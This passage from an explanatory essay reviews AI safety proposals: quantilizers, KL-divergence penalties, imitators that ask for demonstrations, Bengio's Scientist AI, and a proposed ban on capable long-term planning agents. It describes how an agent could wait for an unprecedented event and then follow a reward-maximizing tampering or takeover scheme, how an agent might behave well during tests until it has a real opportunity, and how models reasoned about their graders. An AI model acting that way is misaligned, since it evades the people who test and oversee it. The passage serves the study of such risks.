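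If a person would take an action with probability p, the quantilizer is guaranteed to take it with probability at most p/q. If a person would never take the action, p is 0, so the quantilizer never takes it either, however small q is. Cohen thinks that an agent with q set to one in a trillion could be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world, provided that it had an exact model of human behavior.

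No learned model is exact. Every real situation is at least slightly new, so a sensible imitator leaves some probability for actions it can't rule out. For example, it might give a one-in-a-million chance to a scheme that no human would carry out but that would bring more reward than anything else.

| Fraction selected | Highest possible chance of the scheme |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
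| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | Certain |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Certain |

If the selected fraction is one in a trillion, the scheme's probability is a million times larger, so the scheme fills the whole selection. Cohen concludes that the agent is then "really just optimizing". The fraction has to stay well above the imitator's uncertainty, which is hard to measure in the unfamiliar situations where it matters.

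### Penalties for departing from a base model

Developers of language models often use a softer limit of the same kind. They begin with a base model trained to predict text, then train it to earn reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model's behavior. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is best under this penalty:

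new probability ∝ base probability × exp(total reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a tampering scheme one chance in a million, and the scheme earns 0.2 more per step than honest work. With β at 1, the scheme becomes as likely as honest work once it lasts about 69 steps. With β at 10, it takes about 690. A fixed penalty therefore restrains an agent less as its horizon grows.

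*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, a long scheme need not have a far smaller base probability than a short one, even though it requires one unlikely act after another. Such an imitator gives some probability to the hypothesis that people behave as they always have until some new event E, and from then on do whatever maximizes reward. If E hasn't happened yet, no data count against this hypothesis. Its extra complexity lowers its probability only once, not at every step of the scheme. If the extra complexity is 30 bits, the imitator must give the whole scheme a probability of roughly one in a billion after E, however many steps the scheme has.

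The agent can therefore wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then follow a nearly reward-maximizing plan at a small total penalty, even if the humans in the training data never behaved that way. More data helps very little, because it can only increase the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

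An agent can also stay close to the base model without staying close to the people that model imitates. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the base model presses it once in a million times. An agent that copies the base model exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does something the person never does.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning and this kind of penalty. The base model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behavior, and the trained agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports their account of how imitators handle uncertainty, but it does not test another step in their argument, that plans with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe.

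Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator. It gives probability only to acts it is confident a person would take, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If it is 99.99% sure that one of a few familiar acts is right, it asks for a demonstration the other 0.01% of the time. The dangerous scheme then has a probability of 0, so neither a quantilizer nor an agent penalized for deviating from the imitator can choose it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The exact version is intractable, and someone has to be available to answer its requests.

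### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. One part comes up with theories to account for data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system isn't supposed to prefer one state of the world to another, so it should have no reason to run the paper test or guard a camera. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

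Forecasts can change what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, the prediction may cause the failure. A system that learned to choose self-fulfilling predictions would resemble Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial defense in one variant of BoMAI. The agent's goal is to help the operator predict events, but when it plans, it treats the recorded outcomes as something its actions can't influence, so it has no incentive to rig them.

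A question-answering system can also become part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would bring in the most money and carry out each answer. The combination would pursue a long-term goal even if the system itself had none. Developers have a commercial reason to do this, because customers pay for work as well as advice. The safety of Scientist AI therefore depends on people continuing to limit its use. Its designers also still have to show that a large network trained to explain data won't acquire goals in training.

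### A ban on the most capable long-term planners

No design helps if developers don't use it, so *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes laws for long-term planning agents. These are systems designed to prefer one plan to another because it better serves a goal over a long period. Under the proposal, governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and would control the resources needed to build them.

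They prefer a ban to safety testing because they doubt that anyone could test such an agent both safely and informatively. A test is dangerous if the agent could do serious harm during it, but an agent that couldn't do serious harm might recognize this and behave well until it had a real opportunity. The versions of o3 that reasoned about their graders make this worry more concrete than it was in 2024, although those models were far from taking control of anything.

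The proposal is hard to turn into a precise rule. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 459 steps, which is under eight minutes for an agent that acts every second and more than a year for one that acts once a day. A regulator would also have to decide how to treat a language model that was trained on short tasks but can write and follow a five-year plan. A ban in one country might also only move the work to another.

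Commercial pressure also works against the proposal. Agents that can finish long projects are worth more to customers, and Farquhar and colleagues noted in early 2025 that developers were training models over longer horizons. A developer that gave up such agents alone would lose business to its competitors. This is a reason to want a common rule, but companies would probably resist one under the same commercial pressure.
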